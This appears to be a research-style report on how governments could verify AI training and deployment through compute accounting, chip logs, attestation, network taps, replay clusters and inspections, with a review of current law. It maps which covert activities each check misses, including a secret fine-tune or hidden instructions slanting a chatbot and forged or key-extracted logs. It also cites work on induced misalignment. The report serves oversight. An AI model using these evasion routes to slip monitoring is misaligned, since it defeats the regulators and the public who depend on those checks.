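Giving a model new hidden instructions is simpler still. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested prompts containing eight examples of bad financial or sports advice. About a third of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 1% or less when the same advice appeared as documents.

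Replay would catch new instructions only if the operator had to register its standing instructions along with the weights. The trusted cluster could then run the model with the registered instructions and compare its answers with the operator's. Without that rule, the operator could hand over whatever instructions it had used, and the answers would match. Outside evidence may be better, because users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their instructions, and statistical tests of the answers could show that something had changed.

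### Which methods would notice

The table assumes that the operator has 100,000 registered chips, every method works as designed, and inspectors have the access they need. "Likely" means the method would probably expose the activity within a month or two. "Partial" means the result depends on conditions described above or on how much the inspector checks.

| Activity | Compute accounting | Chip records | Transcripts | Sensors | Inference-only checks | Main reason |
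|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP on registered chips | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | It needs at least 39% of a month's capacity, but transcripts cover only declared runs |
| Small undeclared fine-tune, during training | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partial | Unlikely | It is smaller than the margin of error, and false alarms hide it from sensors |
| Altered weights serving customers | Unlikely | Likely | Partial | Unlikely | Partial | The weights stay in memory, but replay depends on how many answers change |
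| Any run on old, exempt or unregistered chips | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Inspectors do not monitor these chips |
| Large run spread over many registered sites | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Partial | Partial | Pooling all the sites reveals the total, while each site alone looks modest |
| Other data or goals in an authorized run | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partial | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only the transcript describes the data |
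| Reinforcement learning fed by permitted inference | Partial | Partial | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partial | Most of the work is real inference |
| New instructions or altered software, same weights | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partial | Replay helps only if the operator has registered both |

Disguises help small fine-tunes more than large runs, because a small job can afford to run several times slower.

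### What the proposals were meant to catch

Shavit's framework does not cover fine-tuning an existing model, though he acknowledges that this can cause substantial harm. Enforcing rules on every small run would mean monitoring what people do on their personal computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. He focuses instead on how the most dangerous models are created, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can spread it undetected.

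Baker and colleagues also set small-scale work aside, because checks based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They would include a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data in their scope, but not necessarily a rule covering all of it, since a small amount of computing could break the stricter rule. They see some benefit in this limit, because it leaves governments less room to overreach, but they acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a pretraining run as a stand-in for risk.

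This is a good defense of rules about capability, because most of these methods can detect a run large enough to produce a more powerful model. It does not help the regulator in the opening example, since the amount of computing in a training run is some evidence of what a model can do but very little evidence of which candidate it favors.

Baker and colleagues think power meters and other sensors would probably miss small-scale use of frontier models because it would fall within their margins of error. It could also involve so few people that whistleblowers might never come forward. They think two of their six approaches might still allow inspectors to oversee it: security features built into the chips and taps on the connections between them. Both give inspectors a direct view of the code and data that the chips handle.

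## Does tamper-resistant logging hardware exist?

Most of the parts exist, but nobody yet sells an AI chip that combines them into a log its owner cannot alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) surveys what manufacturers already provide and what is missing. Data-center chips can block firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and can sign an attestation with a secret key that identifies the individual chip. Some also offer confidential computing, which runs a job inside a secure enclave and encrypts the data that enters and leaves it. NVIDIA's H100 has dedicated circuits for this encryption.

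Manufacturers built these features to protect a chip's user from outsiders, such as hackers or a cloud company's staff. An inspector needs protection from the user, who may own the chip and can work on it in private indefinitely. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to retest the existing components against this threat before anyone relies on them.

### What a reliable log needs

Suppose a chip has to report every hour how many clock cycles it has run. The operator might forge a report, delete one or resend an old one. Signing each report with the chip's secret key guards against forgery. The chip can also number its reports with a monotonic counter, which can only go up, so that a deleted report leaves a gap and a resent one repeats a number the inspector has already seen.

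O'Gara and colleagues write that the chip also needs secure meters, a trustworthy clock, and protected memory that keeps the key and the counter when the power is off. It may need its own power source too, because switching the chip off could give the operator a chance to tamper with it.

Such a log would show how long the chip worked but not what it was doing. Weight snapshots would add that information, but the firmware would need access to the chip's memory. Either way, every entry depends on the secret key, because an operator that extracted it could sign a consistent log of work that never happened. The log alone would not be enough to detect the forgery.

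### Attestation when the operator holds the chip

Confidential computing requires trust in the chip's designer and in how that company manages its keys, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. It adds that the technology usually gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that current versions don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

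In 2025, several university teams with access to the inside of a server got past the memory protection in Intel's and AMD's data-center processors. In one project, TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation signing keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also showed that this undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on an Intel or AMD processor in the same server. Intel and AMD responded that their products' protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind.

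That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, since cloud companies guard their buildings and have little reason to attack their own machines. But it excludes the most important case for an inspector, which is an operator tampering with its own machines. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

How much this matters depends on the operator. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguish three situations. In the mildest, an operator will spend little on cheating and is very afraid of discovery. In the next, it will spend a lot but still wants to stay hidden. In the worst, it doesn't care who finds out. Attestation may be good enough for the mildest situation. To forge its log, a company would need engineers to take servers apart and keep quiet about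 it, which is a considerable risk to take to hide the training of one slanted chatbot. A government could order the same work in a secure building, with less risk of a leak.

### Chips that report on themselves

The CNAS group proposed "governable" chips in 2024. A secure module on the chip would measure the chip's activity and sign the measurements so that an inspector could check them remotely. This design is the smallest step from current products and shares their weakness, since the module can be trusted only to the extent that its key is protected.

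In the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, described the "fixed set", in which the manufacturer would build hardware limits on the connections between groups of chips. The inspector would know which chips could work together and would not need a log of their work. O'Gara and colleagues argue that because chips in large clusters fail often, somebody must be able to replace them without opening the group to others. They also argue that tampering with a few devices might defeat the limit for a whole cluster, whereas an operator falsifying logs would have to alter every chip used in the run.

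O'Gara and colleagues also describe licensing, in which a chip would run only while it held a signed license for a certain amount of work. The operator would have to request a new license when that ran out, and the requests would give the inspector a running total of the chip's use. Licensing needs the same secure meters and memory as a log.

### A second processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, which Scher and Thiergart would use to take snapshots. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "guarantee processor" that shares an enclosure with the AI chip and sits between the chip and everything else. It can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, as well as parts of the chip's internal state. It can also combine reports from many chips into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP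 to train, without revealing the exact figure.

If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both processors, including the signing key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. The sensors and the wiping circuit would be independent of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

Companies already sell small security devices that erase their keys when someone tampers with them. Extending this to AI chips is harder because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release that heat while still preventing physical access. The enclosure also makes repairs harder.

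False alarms are another problem. If each chip's enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. A design that permanently disabled the chip each time would lose a tenth of the cluster every year.

Hardware that shows visible traces of tampering may be enough for an inspector who only wants to check logs. To hide the 3,819-chip run in Shavit's example, an operator would have to tamper with every chip, and about 60 random inspections would have a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them. If inspectors detected tampering on only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need to examine 120 chips for the same chance, and if they detected it on one in a hundred, about 6,000. Cheap seals and packaging could therefore be very useful if they were reasonably hard to repair, but researchers have not yet tested them extensively on high-performance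 AI chips.

The table compares the main designs, including open roots of trust and devices outside the chip, which the next part of this section describes.

| Design | What it records | What the inspector must assume | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on current chips | The software a chip has loaded | The owner has not extracted the key, and the manufacturer is honest | On sale |
| CNAS's governable chips | Signed measurements of a chip's use | The secure module resists its owner | Some parts on sale, but not the logging |
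| RAND's fixed sets | Which chips can exchange data quickly | The operator has not altered the group | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Data passing in and out of the chip, and totals such as FLOP | The enclosure detects break-ins, and all parties trust the guarantee processor | Proposal, with research on components |
| Open roots of trust | The firmware loaded at start-up | The finished chip matches the published design | Designs published |
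| Tamper-evident seals | Whether someone has opened a device | The operator cannot repair or copy the seal | Little tested on AI chips |
| Devices outside the chip | Network traffic, as hashes, or power use | Inspectors can guard the wiring and find every connection | Small prototypes |

### Who signs the firmware?

In Shavit's scheme, the manufacturer signs the firmware that keeps the records, so the inspector has to trust the manufacturer. A regulator may accept this if the manufacturer is subject to the same courts, but rival governments are unlikely to. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. The United States would have the same reason to doubt firmware signed by a Chinese company. Operators also worry that firmware that can read a model's weights might help somebody steal them.

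The FlexHEG proposal calls for an open design that anyone can audit and rules that a group of states could set jointly. Each chip's guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or stop the chip from working. This would keep security fixes current but also give power to whoever approves the updates. If two governments both had to sign each update, either could halt the other's chips within three months by refusing. The interval can be lengthened, which would reduce this risk but leave known flaws in place for longer.

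Some of the hardware is open too. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, is a design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks the firmware at start-up and lets others verify it afterwards. Anyone can read the design, but an inspector also has to know that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem.

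In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya doubts that governments can soon build a processor that two rival states would both trust, and he recommends that the field give this goal low priority. He cites research in which a malicious change to a chip's materials added no components, left the layout unchanged, and was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronic instruments that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

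### Devices that each side trusts separately

In Cankaya's alternative, each government uses equipment it trusts and monitors what the other's equipment sends out. As in the gateway design described earlier, network taps record hashes of the traffic and a trusted cluster replays a sample. Here, though, the cluster contains two sets of computers, one from each government, and releases a result only if both sets produce the same one.

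Each time one side's computers deliberately disagree, they can leak a single yes-or-no signal, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how many faults to tolerate. They would also need a way to tell honest faults from cheating. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters made by fusing glass fibers, which contain no logic and which either side can examine in a laboratory.

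This removes the need for a shared chip, but the equipment still needs physical security. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will protect it for as long as it operates, and he treats seals only as an extra layer. A talk titled *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* similarly proposes extending the chips' own security features to cover a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

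### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years applies to one version of FlexHEG, and they thought most of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, expects that governments could verify rules on data-center AI "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built devices in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows one to two years for developing the technology, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

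These are judgments about what a well-funded program could do. Redesigning the AI chip itself would probably take longer, since O'Gara and colleagues expect such changes could take several years to reach production.

The outside devices look cheap compared with the chips they would monitor. Cankaya estimates that taps at a data center's boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price, and optical taps on the links inside it about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $5 billion data center, that is under $500,000 at the boundary and $10 million to $75 million inside. These estimates exclude guards and the trusted cluster. He thinks political acceptance will require the total cost of added equipment to stay below 10%, and ideally below 1%.

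Engineers had made some progress by 2026 but were still planning demonstrations. About 40 people met in Berkeley at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, they largely agreed on a first system to build, which would use add-on devices and a trusted cluster and would not depend on either side's chips. Programmable network cards would be easier to experiment with than custom circuits but less secure. The participants thought the field was short of people and money, and they found essentially no researchers in mainland China working on treaty verification.

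Participants at the larger May meeting thought that current methods could prove which version of a model is running, and that this was commercially useful. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's answers so that others could trace them to particular weights. Such signatures would be more useful to the regulator in the opening example than a log of chip-hours, but the regulator would still have to trust the hardware that held the signing key.

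A more demanding test is under way on two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the test's first configuration. A module on each server starts before the main computer, checks the firmware and signs readings of power use. The processors attest to the model they have loaded, and a network device enforces traffic limits. Another machine compares all of this with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt linked to the previous one.

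The independent team will try, among other things, to fake attestations, falsify power readings and tamper with the hardware. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. The project will take 18 months. Lucid Computing says that even a successful result would not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the company considers the hardest part to be the number of devices and proving that each one was installed correctly.

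Amodo Design reviewed 17 areas of engineering needed for network taps and replay and rated only four as active, according to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap. Lucid Computing reports that the areas not on track include the security of the computers that would do the replaying, physical audits, and assurance that taps are correctly installed.

### Chips already installed

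Every year of delay adds chips without these features. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, about 210 million H100-equivalents without these protections would already exist when a secure chip went on sale in mid-2028. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable, and Baker and colleagues warn that a scheme relying on security inside the chip might require operators to replace insecure chips.

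Some changes need only new firmware, if the chip already has the necessary security features. Taps, sensors and some versions of FlexHEG could be added to existing servers, although Baker and colleagues think that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Installing such devices across a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has 12,500 servers of eight chips each, would take about six team-years if a team needed an hour to install and check a device on each server.

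## What access to data centers would governments need, and at what cost in secrecy?

Teams can fit monitoring devices to 12,500 servers only if the operator lets them into the building. Most other methods also need an outsider to handle a chip, attach a probe, watch a test or check secret files on a trusted cluster. All of these methods require the operator to give up some secrecy, and how much it will give up depends on who wants access.

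### Inspecting a chip

Shavit's scheme needs only occasional physical access. The inspector draws a chip at random from the directory of chips and owners, asks the operator to produce it, and compares its serial number with the directory. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, so the inspector can read it both through software and on the chip itself.

Scher and Thiergart warn that plain serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. A chip could be identified more securely by a secret key inside it or by a "physical unclonable function", a circuit whose behavior depends on tiny random differences between chips. They think making these methods robust would take one to three years.

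The inspector then checks the stored hashes against the operator's transcripts and looks for tampering, especially with the mechanism that allows only signed firmware to start. An operator might also claim that a chip no longer exists. If many of its chips disappeared or turned up damaged beyond recognition, Shavit proposes that the inspector or a group of governments investigate.

Inspections can take place in the data center, which is cheaper when one building holds several of the chosen chips, or at a neutral site, which suits an operator that does not want inspectors inside. For the operator with 100,000 H100s, catching Shavit's 3,819-chip run takes about 62 inspections a month. If each inspected chip came from a different eight-chip server, and each server was away for three days, the operator would lose about 1,500 of its three million monthly chip-days, or 0.05%. Shavit suggests that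 companies start practicing inspections now with nonprofits and government bodies, which would also give better estimates of the cost.

### Equipment that stays in the building

Other methods require the inspector or the inspector's equipment to stay in the data center, as with probes that measure electrical current. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that making enough sensors for them could take from many months to a couple of years. Baker and colleagues note that using one sensor per rack would require far fewer devices but give less precise results.

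Network taps need access to a data center's cables. A tap on the outside links can work with hashes of the traffic, but a tap between chips has to read the data itself. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap between chips is useful only if the chips exchange unencrypted data or the operator shares the decryption key. Either choice could make the operator's weights easier to steal.

A monitor that learns the declared work, like Kimpson's, needs a trustworthy reference recording. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator runs its usual permitted work while an inspector reads the code and records power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector needs only the sensors, but they must repeat the session after any major change to the operator's software or models. Scher and Thiergart note that the inspector may struggle to confirm that the chips are running the code the inspector was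 shown. To protect the code, they suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

| Method | Access the operator has to give | What else an inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | A few randomly chosen chips, on site or at a neutral site | Roughly how much work each chip did |
| Chip counts and cameras | Entry to the building and permanent cameras | The site's layout, its security, and the number and type of chips |
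| Power sensors | A guarded device on each chip, rack or building | When large training runs start and stop |
| Reference recording | Supervised sessions, with sight of the code | Model designs and training or serving software |
| Network taps | Every outside link, and perhaps the links between chips | The volume and timing of traffic, and its contents if the tap can read them |
| Replay | A trusted cluster that can load weights, data and customers' conversations | Potentially everything, if the cluster leaks |
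| Code review | The programs, and often the data | Training methods |

### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue, partly on the basis of timing, that access can make up for missing technology. They estimate that governments could set up a registry of chips and have inspectors count them within a year. Cameras could also show whether anybody had added or modified chips. They estimate that joint monitoring of everything passing through a data center's doors would take less than two years, ping-based location checks two to four years, and a mutually trusted data center one to six.

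Inspectors can also replace some of the more complicated tools for checking what chips do. They could read each job's code to see whether it was part of a large training run. They could also confirm that some chips were idle by seeing them, in Scher and Thiergart's example, stacked on a table instead of installed in server racks.

This approach saves engineering time but requires more political agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers are as committed as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. An inspector who reads a company's code also sees the information that zero-knowledge proofs and trusted clusters would keep hidden.

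The secret fine-tune of a chatbot before an election would be harder to detect. It would take 200 chip-hours, or five hours on five eight-chip servers. An inspector living in the data center would see no new chips or moved cables, and the 40 chips would draw at most about 0.04% of the cluster's power, too little to notice.

If the inspector could also open a randomly chosen server every ten minutes and see what it was running, each look would have a 0.04% chance of landing on one of the five servers. The 30 looks during those five hours would together have about a 1.2% chance of finding the job. A 90% chance would require a look every three seconds. For a run on 16,000 chips, 14 looks would be enough for a 90% chance.

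The operator's list of jobs would help more, but only if the company had logged the fine-tune. If it had not, random checks would expose the omission only 1.2% of the time. Resident inspectors can therefore replace a good deal of the technology for counting chips and ruling out large runs, but they would catch a small fine-tune mainly through honest records or an employee who told them about it.

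### Regulators and rival governments

Shavit points out that a regulator checking a company in its own country can impose civil and criminal penalties, and that regulators often require companies to keep records, as with financial transactions. Depending on its legal powers, a regulator may not need the company's consent to visit, and an engineer who lies to it may face prosecution. These penalties make imperfect checks more useful, since even a 10% chance of finding an altered chip may be enough to deter a company whose executives could go to prison.

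The company may still worry that officials might leak information to competitors or misuse it themselves. But a domestic regulator will not usually help a foreign state build a rival model.

A government cannot force a rival to accept inspections. Shavit calls his framework "fundamentally non-coercive" because it works only while the inspected state takes part, and that state can send the inspectors home at any time. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, an end to cooperation on AI, and attacks as possible responses to a serious violation. They hope the threat of these responses would deter violations, because using any of them would also hurt the country that responded.

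If inspectors find a forbidden training run at a company, rival governments also have to decide whether the company acted alone or on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the host government to report violations on its own territory, since it can probably detect them sooner than foreign inspectors can. Rival governments could then treat a report as a sign that the company acted alone, and a failure to report as a sign that the government was involved.

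### When the government is the violator

A domestic regulator is little help when its own government wants the secret training. If a chatbot were secretly trained to favor the party in power, the officials responsible for detecting the training might answer to the people who benefited. They could choose to inspect only the chips they expected to be clean, or not publish what they found. Foreign inspectors working under a treaty on large training runs would probably have no right to check how a chatbot discussed another country's election. The evidence would have to come from employees and from outsiders who tested the chatbot's answers.

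A government that cheats on an international agreement can do more than a company can. Scher and Thiergart assume that it might spend billions of dollars on secret AI projects and billions more on defeating the checks. They therefore want checks that make violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long.

A government can also choose who knows about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 people named as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 529 for Meta's Llama 3. With so many people involved, a leak is a real risk, and Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings with inspectors to give employees a chance to report violations. But they concede that a state could limit a violation to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people a secret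 training project needs.

National intelligence agencies might notice violations that inspectors miss. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secret data center with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts of electricity. They note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can supply that much, so a government might not need the public grid. At the same rate, the 3,819 chips in Shavit's example would need about 5 megawatts. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show which of them do AI work.

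Known military sites raise a different problem, because the other side knows they exist but cannot expect to see inside. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. It rates the prospects for verification as better at data centers than for AI in weapons, where it calls them "very limited" now and "limited" after five years of serious work.

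Two governments could exempt classified sites, but the exemption would have to be small, because a site with 5,000 H100s at full speed could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days. Alternatively, each side could keep a declared number of chips in secret buildings, and inspectors would count the chips that pass through the doors but learn nothing about the work inside. A limit of 100 H100s would allow at most about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, which is still enough for small fine-tunes.

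*Verification for International AI Governance* also recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then visit the chips without passing other things the military wants to hide. If the military's work had to remain in ordinary data centers, a trusted cluster could check it and report only whether the work broke the rules, but the military would have to bring its models and data to a machine partly under a rival's control. Scher and Thiergart say model weights and designs could, in some futures, be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

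### What could leak, and how to limit it

A trusted cluster has to protect the operator from theft and the inspector from false results. Baker and colleagues propose that each side handle its own protection. The inspector supplies, secures and runs the computers. The operator controls the room around them, blocks outside connections and, if necessary, encloses the room in a metal cage that stops radio waves. The operator also searches people as they leave and makes sure that the screens show only what they should. Somebody might still take a bribe, but operators already accept that risk in their own data centers. Shavit compares such clusters to the secured centers where the US Census Bureau gives researchers access to confidential data.

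If the cluster reports only "pass" or "fail", each check releases one bit of information. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 6.5 trillion bits. An inspector who ran a million checks a day and used every result to copy the weights would need almost 18,000 years.

Limits on the amount of information protect training methods much less well. Ten bits are enough to give the size of a secret model to three digits, and one bit can reveal whether a competitor uses a particular technique. The operator can guard against such leaks by reading the tests beforehand and checking that each result contains only what the two sides agreed to share. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator that knows the tests can find ways to pass them while breaking the rules. They also suggest restricting what a test program may do, for example by letting it run the model but not read individual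 weights.

Power readings can also reveal secrets, even though they contain little data. A meter for a whole building that takes two readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 350 kilobytes a day, less than many photographs. A rival could still use the readings to find out when a company started and finished its next large training run. Keeping the recordings on site and sending out only alarms would hide most of this, although an inspector investigating an alarm would presumably want to see the recording.

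Probes on single chips could reveal more. Shavit notes that an operator might use a side-channel attack, which infers a secret from traces such as the timing of a calculation, to steal a chip's signing key and fake its logs. A hostile inspector could in principle use a probe to steal the key the same way and forge records that incriminate the operator. Probes that take readings less often would give a spy less information, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy with far fewer readings.

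The monitoring devices might also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs, oversee the manufacturing, and scan the finished devices. The devices should have no internet connection, which would make it harder for them to send data out and for anyone to send a command to many of them at once.

The operator could also take apart a random sample of devices, but sampling is less useful to the operator than to the inspector. If one in a hundred of the 12,500 devices had been altered, dismantling about 230 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one altered device. If a rival had altered only one device, which may be enough for spying, the chance would be under 2%. The ban on outside connections therefore matters more than sampling.

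Inspectors who visit data centers could also learn secrets. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. They also suggest limiting employee interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions.

Inspections could also expose customers' private conversations. A regulator looking for a chatbot that favors one candidate has the most reason to examine conversations about the election, which show what individual voters asked and thought. Strict replay can keep most of these conversations private, because only the number of mismatches has to leave the cluster. But if the software finds suspicious answers, someone may have to read them to tell whether the cause is political bias or a software fault. The company could remove names and account details first, though people often identify themselves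 in what they write.

Even the list of data centers is sensitive, since an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the same danger.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

In 2025, China and NVIDIA publicly disputed the kind of function that monitoring hardware would need. In mid-July, the US government allowed NVIDIA to resume selling its H20 chips in China. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and demanded an explanation and supporting documents (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

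The regulator attributed its concern to unnamed American AI experts, who it said had disclosed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. According to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, the regulator said it was acting to protect Chinese users' data under the country's laws on network security, data security and personal information. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill calling for such functions, the Chip Security Act, that May.

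NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* went further, stating that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It was also aimed at people in the United States who wanted such controls.

Some proposals for monitoring AI training would deliberately build similar functions into chips, such as location checks that track a chip and licensing that can stop it from working. Under an open agreement, these functions would differ from a backdoor because the chip's owner would know about them and both countries' chips would have them. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would have given the United States information about chips in China without giving China anything in return. But even under an open agreement, a rival's ability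 to switch off a chip would be just as dangerous, and the chip's owner would still have to rule out undeclared functions.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to limit remote control of chips. One is to require several parties to approve any action that stops a chip. The other is to have a few of the operator's own chips issue the licenses while the inspector monitors all communication with them. The inspector would then know how much computing the operator had authorized but could not withhold a license. The operator would need spare license-issuing chips in secure places, since a saboteur who destroyed the only ones could halt its data centers.

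Governments could also leave out remote shutdown and use the hardware only to keep records. This would address China's complaint about control but not its complaint about tracking, because compute accounting requires the inspector to know where the chips are. Visits and cameras would provide the same information without adding a function to the chip, but they would require letting inspectors in.

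### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many on-site inspections to allow. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were necessary because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than an expert's calculation.

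They also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections should work. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

The schemes for AI chips would require much more access than either side proposed in 1963. Monthly inspections at a single data center would mean 12 visits a year. Shipping the chosen servers to a neutral site would avoid the visits, which is a strong argument for Shavit's design, but it would not work for sensors, taps and reference recordings.

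Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state also reveals the other's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. He thinks AI makes this worse because inspectors can use it to learn more from the same records, both about compliance and about everything else. If governments respond by hiding more, opponents at home can use the growing uncertainty to demand still more access.

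States accepted intrusive inspection in some later treaties. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles and in return could be confident that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The treaties also provided for continuous monitoring, which Scher and Thiergart use as a model for watching the doors of data centers. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

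START is a closer precedent for counting chips than for rerunning their computations. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who checks a chip's computations directly may learn enough to reproduce secret work. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. If governments follow that pattern, they may agree on large training runs, which they can check with chip counts and sampled records, and leave out small fine-tunes and classified sites.

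Daley looks for an agreement that would require less access. In his example, the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance but could still carry it out under monitoring. A joint office would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for closer access only when the evidence suggested a violation. Baker and colleagues describe similar steps for ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The inspected state would give up its most sensitive information only in cases that seemed to require it.

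Daley does not claim such a bargain is always available. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A government that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would lose by warning its rival and have little reason to let inspectors in on any terms.

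## What can governments inspect under current law and agreements?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 gives officials a specific right to enter a data center and examine its chips to find out what a company has trained. The nearest equivalent is an EU power to demand access to a particular model, which can include its weights and the systems that host it. The table compares the main laws.

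| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must companies report training compute? | Does fine-tuning count? | What can officials examine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, if the developer does it; for other companies, only above about a third of the original compute | Documents, source code, weights and hosting systems |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOP | No separate rule | Company reports |
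| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Yes, toward a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Company reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No, though a state office can add rules | Same definition as California's | Company reports |
| China's rules on generative AI services | In force since 2023 | No | No compute threshold | Explanations of training data and algorithms, with technical support |

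### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different kinds of task) poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the notice should include the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and the estimation method. Companies should make this estimate before they start a large pretraining run, so the notice may be due before training ends.

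Most developers must also keep technical documentation on the training process, computing resources and energy use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The reported figure would be of limited use in a compute ledger because the guidelines accept any estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 30% is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the legal threshold. That is about 9 million chip-hours, two and a half times the unaccounted entry in the example ledger for 100,000 chips.

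Companies can also leave some chip use out of the total, such as failed experiments, tests of the model, the training of models that score its answers, and operations repeated to save memory. These exclusions make sense for judging how capable a model is, but an inspector matching chip-hours to declared work would need to count all of this use. The total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the company later discarded.

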